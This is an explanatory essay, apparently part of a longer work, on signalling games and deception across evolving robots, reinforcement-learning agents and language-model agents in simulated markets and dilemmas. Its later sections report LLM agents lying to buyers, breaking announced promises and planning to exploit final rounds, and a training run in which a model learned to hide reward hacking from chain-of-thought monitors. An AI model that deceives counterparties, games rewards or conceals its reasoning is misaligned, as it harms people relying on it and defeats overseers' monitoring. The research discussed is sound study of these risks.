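Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, simulated groups of ten robots in an arena three metres square with a food source and a poison source. Both sources shone red, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. Robots gained a point for each unit of time at the food and lost one for each unit at the poison. Each robot could also shine a blue light that the others could see. Shining it did not directly lower a robot's score, but only eight robots could fit around the food, and they sometimes pushed each other away.

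Each generation had 1,000 robots in 100 groups. The best 20% of the robots became parents, and the researchers assigned the offspring to groups at random, so robots in the same group were not close relatives. The researchers ran 500 generations and repeated the experiment 20 times.

In a first version of the experiment, every robot's blue light was on half of the time, wherever the robot was, so a single light carried no information about the robot's location. But robots that found the food stayed there, and more lights therefore shone near the food than elsewhere. After nine generations, robots were moving towards blue light.

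Mitri and colleagues then let the use of the light evolve too. To measure information, they divided each robot's view into four quarters, ranked these by the amount of blue light, and recorded how often the food lay in each rank. If H is the uncertainty about which rank contains the food, the index is

I = (log 4 − H) ÷ log 4

It is 0 if brightness has no connection with the direction of the food and 1 if the connection is perfect.

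| Generation | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Robots shone their lights about half of the time everywhere |
| 16 | Information peaked at 0.12 |
| 23 onwards | Information stayed below its level in the first version |
| 36 | Attraction to blue light began to fall, and fell until about generation 200 |
| 53 onwards | Robots shone their lights less at the food than near the poison |
| 500 | The lights still carried some information, and robots were still slightly attracted to them |

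The peak of 0.12 corresponds to 0.24 bits out of a possible 2. The index would have this value if, for example, the food were in the brightest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the other three 16% of the time.

A robot that shone its light at the food attracted competitors, so selection favoured robots that stayed dark there. The harm depended on how strongly blue light attracted other robots. As the lights became less informative, that attraction weakened, and so did selection for staying dark. In the applicant game, the gain from lying similarly shrinks as trust declines. The order of events also matches that game, since the robots' attraction to light kept rising for about 20 generations after the lights were most informative.

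But the robots' attraction to light didn't disappear. It settled at about 0.06, compared with 0.2 in the first version, on a scale where 1 means that robots always approach a light. Mitri and colleagues attribute this to mutation, which keeps producing robots that shine their lights at the food when selection is too weak to remove them all. In the applicant game, experimentation similarly keeps a few employers trusting the claim.

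The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Selection for concealment was stronger when robots were more attracted to light, but the correlation averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 runs. The researchers also tried a mutation rate 100 times lower from generation 250 onwards. By the end, robots at the food had their lights on 8% of the time instead of 12%, but the information did not fall, because these robots were better at finding the food and the larger number there made up for each one using its light less.

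Crowding may matter as much as mutation. The food area covers 2.4% of the arena, so if half of the robots are there, they are packed about 40 times as densely as the rest. To give the food area no more light per square metre than the rest of the arena, they would have to shine their lights about a fortieth as often as the other robots. Mitri and colleagues compare this to a rodent on the forest floor, which can learn to move more quietly but can't avoid making some noise that an owl might hear. An applicant's words have no such physical link to how strong the applicant is.

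Individual robots also differed greatly. In the last ten generations, 62% never shone their lights at the food, while 11% did so more than half the time. About a third moved away from blue light. Weak selection seems to have been enough to produce this variation among both senders and receivers, though biologists might read it as a sign of a hybrid equilibrium.

### Relatives and rivals

An earlier experiment in the same kind of arena showed that communication depends heavily on common interest. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) formed groups of ten identical or ten unrelated robots, then selected either the best individuals or the best groups. The table compares each combination with robots that had no working lights.

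| Robots in a group | What the researchers selected | Effect of the lights on performance |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | The best groups | Better |
| Identical | The best individuals | Better |
| Unrelated | The best groups | Better |
| Unrelated | The best individuals | Worse |

Either relatedness or selection of whole groups was therefore enough for useful communication to evolve. With both, robots in 12 of the 20 runs evolved to light up near the food and approach blue light. In the other eight, they lit up near the poison, and in seven of these they avoided blue light. Populations that signalled food scored higher on average (260 points against 197), but none changed from one code to the other in the last 200 generations. Changing only the signal or only the response would have disrupted a working system. Where robots signalled poison less reliably, four populations did switch to signalling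 food.

When the researchers selected the best individuals from unrelated groups, robots tended to shine their blue lights far from the food. Others still approached blue light in 17 of the 20 runs, and these groups did worse than groups without lights. Floreano and colleagues suggest that the attraction evolved earlier, when robots used their lights at random and the area around the food was bright because robots gathered there. Shining a light elsewhere could then draw competitors away. The attraction was weakening by the end, as expected if receivers were slowly adapting to the deception.

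The crowd also helped communication begin. In *Simulating the Real Origins of Communication*, simulated agents started with no tendency to send signals or respond to them. Communication never emerged in 500 runs of 1,000 generations, although it would have benefited the agents. The obstacle, as *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* notes, is that neither a signal nor a response helps on its own, which also keeps collapsed communication from restarting. The robots' blue lights avoided this problem because they became informative before any robot evolved to use them as a signal.

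### Negotiators that repeat one symbol

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns within its own lifetime. It tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that bring higher rewards. In most recent work, the agent is a neural network, and its messages are symbols that start with no meaning.

In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of agents to divide peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent had private values for the items. The agents took turns sending a string of symbols and proposing a division until one accepted the other's latest proposal. If they ran out of turns, both got nothing. In one version, agents could see each other's symbols but not the proposals, so they could convey information only through the symbols, which had no direct effect on their rewards.

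Selfish agents received the value of their own items, while prosocial agents received the total value that both obtained. To test what the messages conveyed, Cao and colleagues trained another network to guess the agents' private values from the messages. Without messages, its accuracy was 20%.

| Agents | Share of best joint reward without messages | Share with messages | Accuracy in guessing the second agent's values |
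|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 77% | 75% | 25% |
| Prosocial | 95% | 99% | 81% |

The selfish agents mostly repeated a single symbol regardless of their values, and proposed to take everything. They did better, at 87%, when they could also see each other's proposals, which were binding once accepted. Among the prosocial agents, the second described its values and the first used them to propose a division. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a review of the field, mentions similar failures of free messages among selfish agents in other games.

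In Crawford and Sobel's theory, a small difference in interests, or bias, only makes messages less precise. Cao and colleagues read the theory as predicting no communication once interests differ by a finite amount, so they thought their result agreed with it. *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) tested agents at many levels of conflict. The sender and receiver each want an act at a certain point on a circle, and the bias is the angle between the two points. With standard learning methods, communication declined as the bias grew and became negligible at about 120°.

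Both sides could still gain from communication beyond that point. Random guessing misses each side's target by 90° on average. If an act falls between the two targets, its distances from them add up to the bias, so at a bias of 120° an act halfway between them would miss each by only 60°.

The agents' communication at smaller biases is also surprising. When a referee exaggerates, each range of abilities has to be longer than the one below it. This pattern can't continue all the way round a circle, so the game has no equilibrium in which each message covers one stretch of the circle. The agents' communication may have depended on codes that kept changing.

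*Emergent Communication under Competition* also distinguishes communication from manipulation, in which messages change the receiver's actions but benefit only the sender. In a re-run of Cao and colleagues' negotiation game, one agent learned to hide its proposal from the other. A channel that helps the pair may still go unused if the agent that has to reveal information doesn't benefit.

### Channels that only look busy

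Agents may send varied symbols that carry no information any receiver uses. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish two tests in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages are statistically related to what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if changing the messages it receives changes its behaviour.

Researchers trained pairs of agents on games in which the payoffs changed every round. Both agents could see all the payoffs, and they exchanged symbols before each chose an action. One agent's symbols seemed to announce its next action. The researchers then trained new agents but replaced every message with a random symbol before it arrived, so no agent could benefit from sending an informative message.

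| Training of agents with two actions each | Mutual information between an agent's messages and its own actions |
|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20 |
| Random symbols replace the messages | 0.20 |
| No training of the part that chooses messages | 0.17 |
| Separate networks choose messages and actions | 0.03 |

The apparent announcements came from the network's design. The same inner layers fed both the choice of action and the choice of symbol, so situations that led to the same action also tended to lead to the same symbol.

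Lowe and colleagues tested whether receivers listened by keeping the game fixed, substituting each possible message, and checking whether the receiver's action probabilities changed. Calcott and colleagues had proposed this kind of intervention for measuring the use of a signal. The message made almost no difference 89% of the time in games with two actions and 99.9% of the time in games with eight. The receivers had little reason to listen, because the visible payoffs alone predicted the other agent's action about as well as the payoffs and the message together.

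A receiver can also be using messages when records of past play don't show it. Suppose a sender always announces its action truthfully, and the receiver always chooses the best reply. If the payoffs change at random from game to game, the best reply to the same announcement will be one action in half the games and the other in the rest. Averaged over all games, messages and replies look unrelated, although the receiver uses every message.

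Researchers more often check whether agents score higher with a channel than without one, but this comparison is fair only if the baseline without a channel uses a sensible strategy. In a navigation task in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (2026), agents without messages learned to stand still and scored 0. A simple program that picked one place to search, also without messages, scored 0.24. A channel that raised the agents' score from 0 to 0.2 would seem useful, even though they would still do worse than the simple program.

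### Why learners settle for babbling

Selfish agents may fail to communicate because their interests conflict, but agents that share every reward can also fail to learn to communicate. In *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019), a speaker sees one handwritten digit and a listener sees another. The speaker sends one of 20 symbols, and both get a reward if the listener gives the correct sum of the two digits. In 50 training runs without extra help, no pair learned to communicate. The listeners were right about 10% of the time, which is the best possible result without messages.

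Early in training, messages are close to random, so the listener learns to ignore them and the pair settles into babbling. Many learning methods also reward agents for varying their choices, to keep them exploring, and this pushes messages back towards randomness.

In the applicant game, a weak signal can be useless to the employer. Suppose applicants and employers wanted the same hires, and strong applicants happened to say a certain word 55% of the time and weak ones 45%. An applicant who used the word would have a 45% chance of being strong, so the employer should still decline. The word becomes useful only when strong applicants say it more than 60% of the time and weak ones less than 40%. Until then, a learning employer gets no reward for noticing the difference.

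The digit game has no such threshold, because all digits are about equally common and even a faint pattern would help a perfect listener. But the benefit seems to have been too small for the agents to learn from. Eccles and colleagues calculated how much each agent could gain by making the best use of the channel, and found that this gain stayed low throughout training.

They then gave agents extra rewards for using the channel at all, whether or not this helped with the task.

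| Extra reward | Runs in which agents learned to communicate |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| To the speaker, for influencing the listener | 0% |
| To the listener, for responding to messages | 88% |
| To the speaker, for sending different messages in different situations | 98% |
| Both of the last two | 100% |

Once one side used the channel, the other had something to learn from. Rewarding the speaker for influencing the listener didn't help, perhaps because a speaker can do that with messages that don't depend on what it sees.

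Given these results, a silent channel is weaker evidence that conflict made communication impossible. But in the negotiation game, prosocial agents of the same design did learn to communicate, which suggests that selfishness was at least part of the problem there. Eccles and colleagues tested extra rewards for listening only on agents with shared rewards, and they note that such rewards could make competing agents easier to exploit.

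*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes a useless channel to learning that has reached the wrong equilibrium rather than learning that hasn't finished. If so, more training may change nothing. Adding symbols doesn't remove a conflict of interest, which limits how many distinct messages can survive.

### Advice that never settles

The most detailed recent result on conflicting interests suggests that communication can survive without reaching an equilibrium. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) put a learning algorithm in the role of Crawford and Sobel's sender. The algorithm continually estimates each message's payoff in each state. It usually sends a message with a high estimated payoff and sometimes sends one at random. The receiver always knows how the algorithm currently chooses messages and responds as well as possible.

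When the sender and receiver share interests, babbling does not last. The receiver can choose any number as its act, and it chooses the average state that a message indicates. If a message is slightly more common in high states, the receiver chooses a slightly higher act. That makes the message more useful to the sender in high states, so the pattern grows. An employer who set salaries would respond to a faint signal in this way, but one who could only accept or decline would not. Calvano and colleagues proved that any outcome at which learning can settle provides substantial information, worth at least 98% of the possible gain in their main example.

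Exploration keeps communication imperfect even when both sides want the same thing. Suppose states range from 0 to 1 and the sender reports them truthfully, except for the 10% of messages it picks at random. The receiver allows for these by moving each response a tenth of the way towards 0.5, so a report of 0.80 leads to an act of 0.77. To get 0.80, the sender has to report about 0.83. It therefore learns to exaggerate, and the most extreme states end up sharing messages.

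Calvano and colleagues proved that when the sender wants higher acts than the receiver, no outcome is stable under the kind of learning they studied, including the equilibria of Crawford and Sobel. In simulations, the sender used one message for all states above some threshold. Below it, almost every state had its own message, but the sender kept shifting to the message for the next state up. The receiver corrected for each shift, and the sender then shifted again. Both sides always did better than in the best equilibrium of the original game.

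This result is more favourable than the cycles between complete opponents, where neither side gained in the long run. But it assumes that the receiver always keeps up with changes in the sender's code. Calvano and colleagues mention simulations by Condorelli and Furlan in which both sides learn and still exchange a substantial amount of information, so the receiver may not need perfect knowledge. Calvano and colleagues give the example of a rental platform that suggests prices to hosts. If the platform prefers higher prices, a host who interprets today's suggestion using last month's code will charge too much.

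## Do messages between language-model agents stay informative?

Neural networks that invent their own signals have to develop a shared code before one can deceive another. Agents built on large language models already share a human language, so a seller's agent can mislead a buyer's agent the first time it falsely describes a jacket as waterproof.

These agents also adapt differently. A language model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to text, change only when a developer trains it. Between training runs, a model that has dealt with a thousand liars responds to the next one as it did to the first, unless its input includes information about the earlier ones. A receiver can therefore become more sceptical in only three ways: it can keep earlier messages from the same task in its input, its developer can retrain it, or a designer can set rules for how it treats messages.

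### What each kind of adaptation predicts

An agent with memory can stop trusting a message during a task, but it trusts the message again when the next task starts with an empty record. Suppose every weak applicant in the applicant game says "I am strong", and each employer is an agent that trusts the claim until it has made three bad hires. Since 60% of applicants are weak, this takes five rounds on average. If a task lasts ten rounds, employers trust the claim about half the time, and lying gains a weak applicant an average of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 per round. The gain doesn't shrink from one task to the next, because each new employer makes the same mistakes again.

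Retraining has lasting effects and changes every copy of a model, but it happens much less often, which gives lying more time to spread. If the same model both sends and receives messages, retraining it to doubt other agents' claims could also change the claims it makes, much as a mutation that weakens a bacterium's response to a signal tends to weaken its signalling too.

Employers could benefit from missing half of all claims, but only if they kept rejecting some applicants they knew to be strong. A designer can solve this commitment problem by building a rule into software. The rule has to make lying unprofitable, because a rule that only tells agents to ignore unsupported claims also hurts honest senders.

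### Advisers that add their bias

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) put eight language models in the role of Crawford and Sobel's sender. Each model saw a number between 0 and 1 and sent one message about it, aiming to make the receiver's estimate too high by a bias b. The receiver was a statistical program fitted to estimate the number from the message, not another language model.

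The table shows information on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The averages leave out one model that often broke the required format.

| Bias b | Most messages possible in equilibrium | Information in the best equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models mostly reported the true number plus their bias. When the bias b was 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Nearly every message was false, but a receiver could recover the true number by subtracting the bias. The models behaved almost the same way whether they were told to maximise their own payoff or asked to be honest.

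These models played only once, so they could not respond to this correction by exaggerating more, as the referee would. Even a receiver who took their numbers literally would be off by at most about 0.12 at the largest bias, while the typical error in the best equilibrium is 0.19.

Some of the models could have been vaguer. When told how many ranges the equilibrium has, the reasoning models correctly named one of those ranges in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the other models almost never did. The messages stayed informative because the senders didn't pursue their own payoff as far as they could, and further training for that payoff might change this.

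### Receivers that expect to be misled

Language models don't always believe the messages they receive. In Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein's *Verification Required* (2026), five models played both sender and receiver in simulated recruitment, insurance claims and used-car sales. The sender knew 12 or 24 facts and chose which to state, truthfully or not. Half of the facts were checkable, but the receiver could check only a few per game, at a cost, before estimating all of them. Both agents knew the rules and each other's aims.

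Receivers often disbelieved what they read. When each fact is weighted by its importance to the receiver, GPT-5-mini rejected claims that made up 56% of the total weight. True claims that it rejected made up 22% of the total, or about two-fifths of the weight it rejected.

The researchers then changed the rules for one pair of models, with Grok 4.1 Fast as sender and GPT-5-mini as receiver. When claims were free and the receiver couldn't check anything, the sender lied more. The receiver became more suspicious, including of true claims, and its estimates became less accurate. When the receiver could see the truth of anything the sender stated, the sender mostly stopped lying and instead left out unfavourable facts.

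The receiver's suspicion rose as theory predicts, but it came from reading the rules, since nothing carried over from earlier games. Mahmud and colleagues also found a way to carry lessons from one game to another without retraining. They recorded which claims the most successful receivers had checked, and how many, and added this information to Grok's instructions. In the larger games, Grok's average payoff as a receiver rose by 6.5%, mainly because it spent less on checking.

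### Promises over ten rounds

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether experience changes agents' behaviour by having groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group, and then acted. The announcements were free and not binding. Afterwards, the agents saw what everyone had done and rated their trust in each other from 1 to 5. Those ratings became part of their instructions for the next round.

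One game was the diner's dilemma, in which a group splits a restaurant bill equally. Each diner gets 3 if everyone orders a cheap meal and 2 if everyone orders an expensive one, but each diner does better individually by ordering the expensive meal. In the public goods game, players also gain by leaving others to contribute to a shared pool. The table shows results for groups whose members all used the same model.

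| Game and model | Share of announcements broken | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma, GPT-5.2 | 90% to 100% in every round | Stayed at 1.0 to 1.2 |
| Diner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% in the first round, 6% in the second, then 12% to 28% | Rose from 1.0 to 2.9 |
| Public goods, Claude Opus 4.6 | Nearly all in the first round, 8% in the last | Rose from 1.0 to 4.2 |

The GPT-5.2 agents behaved like the applicants in the free applicant game. After announcing the cheap meal, they nearly always ordered the expensive one, so the announcement carried no information about who would cooperate. The other agents gave them almost the lowest possible trust, but they kept making the same announcement for all ten rounds because this distrust gave them no reason to stop.

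Claude's agents broke far fewer announcements after the first round, which wouldn't happen after a collapse in the applicant game. They did so possibly because the same agents met again, so breaking a promise could make others less willing to cooperate later. Shi and colleagues caution that the agents may instead have been reacting to details of their instructions. Fewer broken announcements also don't necessarily mean more cooperation, because an agent could truthfully announce that it would order the expensive meal.

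Experience can also make agents less reliable. In the volunteer's dilemma, where everyone loses unless someone makes a sacrifice, GPT-5.2 failed to do what it had announced 10% of the time in the first round and over 30% of the time by the fifth. Shi and colleagues suggest that it learned to leave the sacrifice to others who had shown they would make it.

The rate of broken promises doesn't by itself measure how much information the messages carry. Llama-4-Maverick's agents broke 98% of their announcements in the diner's dilemma, but they did so by announcing the expensive meal and ordering the cheap one. They earned 2.99 each, almost the most the group could get. If some of them had instead announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one, the false announcements would have revealed exactly what each agent was about to order.

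Memory did less to protect receivers in mixed groups, where some models treated announcements as commitments and others treated them as nonbinding. The resulting payoff differences appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten, even though the models that earned less had records of earlier rounds.

### Does distrust discipline the sender?

Agents can usually notice that another agent is deceiving them. In *LH-Deception* (2025), a supervising agent oversaw another agent through 14 tasks and updated a trust score between −1 and 1 after each. DeepSeek V3-0324 behaved deceptively about 80% of the time, and its supervisor's average trust fell below −0.75. Gemini 2.5 Pro deceived much less and kept a higher trust score. But a low score protects the supervisor only if it changes what the supervisor does.

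Distrust can reduce lying only if senders also respond to it. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) varied how much simulated customers trusted an agent at the start. Averaged over 18 models, agents without instructions to deceive lied in about 24% to 25% of the rounds in which they owed the customer something, whether initial trust was low, medium or high. Trust strongly affected whether the lies succeeded, and customers who started out more trusting lost more trust by the end.

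Unlike the weak applicants, these agents didn't lie more when customers were more likely to believe them. Customers can still protect themselves by distrusting the agents, but this doesn't make the agents more honest.

### Sellers that pad their listings

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of the everyday case, in which most sellers make the same kind of attractive claim. Sellers' agents received some of the true features of real products and wrote competing listings. Although the agents had instructions to be honest, 63% to 80% of the features they added were false, depending on the model and the competitive pressure. Rewording the instructions helped substantially with only two of the four models, and only when the new wording warned of a penalty to the seller's reputation.

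Yang and colleagues also asked language models to choose, as buyers, between an honest listing and one for the same product with invented features. When the false listing had just one invented feature, Gemma-3-27B chose it 80% of the time. GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash chose it at least 95% of the time, and Llama-3.3-70B almost always did.

This preference makes false claims profitable, but it doesn't prove the buyers were gullible. Suppose half of all jackets are waterproof, every seller of a waterproof jacket says so, and 70% of the other sellers claim the same. A jacket with the claim is waterproof with probability 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.35), or 59%, while one without it never is. At the same price, a sensible buyer picks the jacket with the claim. A better test of gullibility would be how much more buyers would pay for that jacket, or whether they would still choose jackets with the claim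 after several bad purchases.

Yang and colleagues show that sellers' agents will fill a market with false claims. The buyers' agents in this experiment had no earlier purchases to learn from, so the results don't show whether they would eventually trust such claims less. The paper leaves the study of buyers that learn from experience for future work.

A buyer must also compare enough sellers to notice that they all make the same claim. An agent that contacts only one or two can easily mistake a claim that every seller makes for a distinctive one. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), agents looked for restaurants and contractors on behalf of simulated customers. Most models contacted only a small share of the businesses in their search results, and customers tended to do worse when the agents had more results to choose from.

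### Ratings and deposits

Platforms can respond to false listings with rules, even if they can't check each claim. Yang and colleagues designed one that uses only complaints. If r is a seller's reputation between 0 and 1, and D is the share of buyers who complain, the seller's reputation falls by

c × (1 + 3.6r) × (D − 0.075)

whenever D is above 0.075, and by nothing otherwise. The platform chooses c, the overall severity. The threshold allows for satisfied buyers who complain by mistake. The term with r makes each excess complaint count up to 4.6 times as much against a highly rated seller, because the model assumes that buyers are less likely to notice lies from sellers they trust.

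In simulated markets, honest sellers kept all of their sales under this rule, compared with 89% without the threshold. Dishonest sellers lost reputation and therefore customers, so the rule protected buyers even from sellers who continued to lie.

However, losing sales barely changed what the sellers' agents wrote. They cut back on false claims only when their reputation fell and a note then prompted them to reconsider the possible causes. If the agents didn't keep this note, they began inventing features again once their reputation recovered, so lying rose and fell as in the applicant game with a costly claim. If they kept it, false claims settled at 20% of added features for Llama and 16% for Gemma. Theories of reputation assume that senders notice when lying stops helping them, but these agents needed prompting to notice.

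Buyers can also demand that sellers put money behind their claims. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market in which GPT-4o played every buyer and seller, with memory of earlier rounds. A seller earned 4 by selling a good product as good, 1 by selling a poor product as poor, and 6 by selling a poor product as good. A deceived buyer lost 4. Buyers could always see sellers' past ratings. In half of the comparison, sellers could also attach a warrant, a deposit of 8 that went to the buyer if the claim proved false.

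| Average of five runs | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 357 | 462 |
| Sales of poor products as good ones | 46 | 14 |
| Total profit of sellers | 1,234 | 1,625 |
| Total benefit to buyers | 776 | 1,485 |

The share of sales that involved this deception fell from 13% to 3%. A seller who lies under a warrant earns 6 if the buyer does nothing and loses 2 if the buyer challenges the claim. If the chance of a challenge is p, the seller earns 6 − 8p on average by lying. Honestly selling a good product earns 4, so lying earns less when p is above 1/4.

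Buyers have a good reason to make these challenges, because a challenge costs 1 and returns 8, turning a deceived buyer's loss of 4 into a gain of 3. The buyer learns the product's quality by using it and keeps the reward for reporting a lie, which avoids the free-riding that weakened employers' checks.

The agents recognised weaknesses in relying on ratings alone. When the researchers asked sellers about their plans, every seller in the ratings-only market intended to exploit the final rounds, when a bad rating would no longer matter. About 63% of responses included a plan to return under a new identity. Verified identities should prevent this, but Lei and colleagues compared only ratings and warrants. Warrants didn't always help. When sellers' agents received messages about a price war, they deceived buyers about as often with warrants as without.

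A visible record of past behaviour also made lies less effective in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), in which agents declared their intentions in a game about using resources sustainably. The agents still lied when others could see that record.

All of these experiments used models with fixed weights, so they don't show what happens when developers retrain receivers that have been deceived. The experiments were also short, and their models had stronger successors by December 2026. None followed a market of learning buyers long enough to show whether a false claim would lose its effect and whether sellers would then stop making it.

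### Penalising an honest message

Retraining can also change the sender, as Google discovered by accident. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it, or have another model monitor it, for signs of misbehaviour. The reasoning is then a signal from the model to its developer, who can use it to retrain the model.

Developers look for reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut that earns a high score without properly doing the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from the accompanying safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

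During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google removed the penalty's access to the reasoning, the wording stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

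The 61% fall makes the model look more honest than it was. If shortcuts really became 26% more common, the number the model mentioned fell by only about 10%, while the number it took without mentioning them roughly quadrupled. The model also seems to have used fewer of the telltale words when it did mention a shortcut.

In the language of signalling games, the model was moving towards pooling on silence. Suppose 20% of solutions used a shortcut at the start, and the model never mentioned one when it hadn't taken it. Bayes' rule then shows what a developer can learn from the reasoning:

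| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions that use a shortcut | 20% | 25% |
| Shortcuts that the model doesn't mention | 11.2% | 36.4% |
| Chance of a shortcut when the model mentions none | 2.7% | 10.9% |
| Mutual information between reasoning and shortcuts | 0.57 bits | 0.40 bits |

If the model had learned never to mention a shortcut, the last figure would have been zero, however clean the reasoning looked.

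Penalising an honest message does more damage than ignoring an uninformative one. In the applicant game, weak applicants are honest when they stay silent. Suppose employers charged them a small amount f for doing so. Lying would then spread according to

dq/dt = 0.6 × (0.2y + f) × q × (1 − q)

Without the penalty for honesty, f, lying stops spreading once employers' trust, y, reaches zero, and some weak applicants may stay honest. If f is above zero, weak applicants can still avoid the penalty by lying after all trust has gone, so lying keeps spreading until every one of them claims to be strong.

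Google's training run similarly gave the model an incentive to hide shortcuts, whether or not anyone believed its reasoning. Penalizing the shortcuts themselves would have worked differently, provided Google could detect them in the solutions without relying on what the model wrote.

Google now tries to prevent this by restricting how its developers train models. *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi's review of the safety report, quotes Google as saying it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal. Developers can still use the model's reasoning to find misbehaviour and to fix training tasks that reward it. To make the model less likely to learn to hide what it does, they give up the most direct way of correcting it.

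The rule removes one reason for a model to hide its reasoning but can't guarantee that the reasoning is honest. According to the review, the released model can often evade monitoring of its reasoning when it has an incentive to, though doing so lowers its performance on hard tasks. That loss is like the effort of faking a portfolio, because it affects only a model that hides its reasoning.
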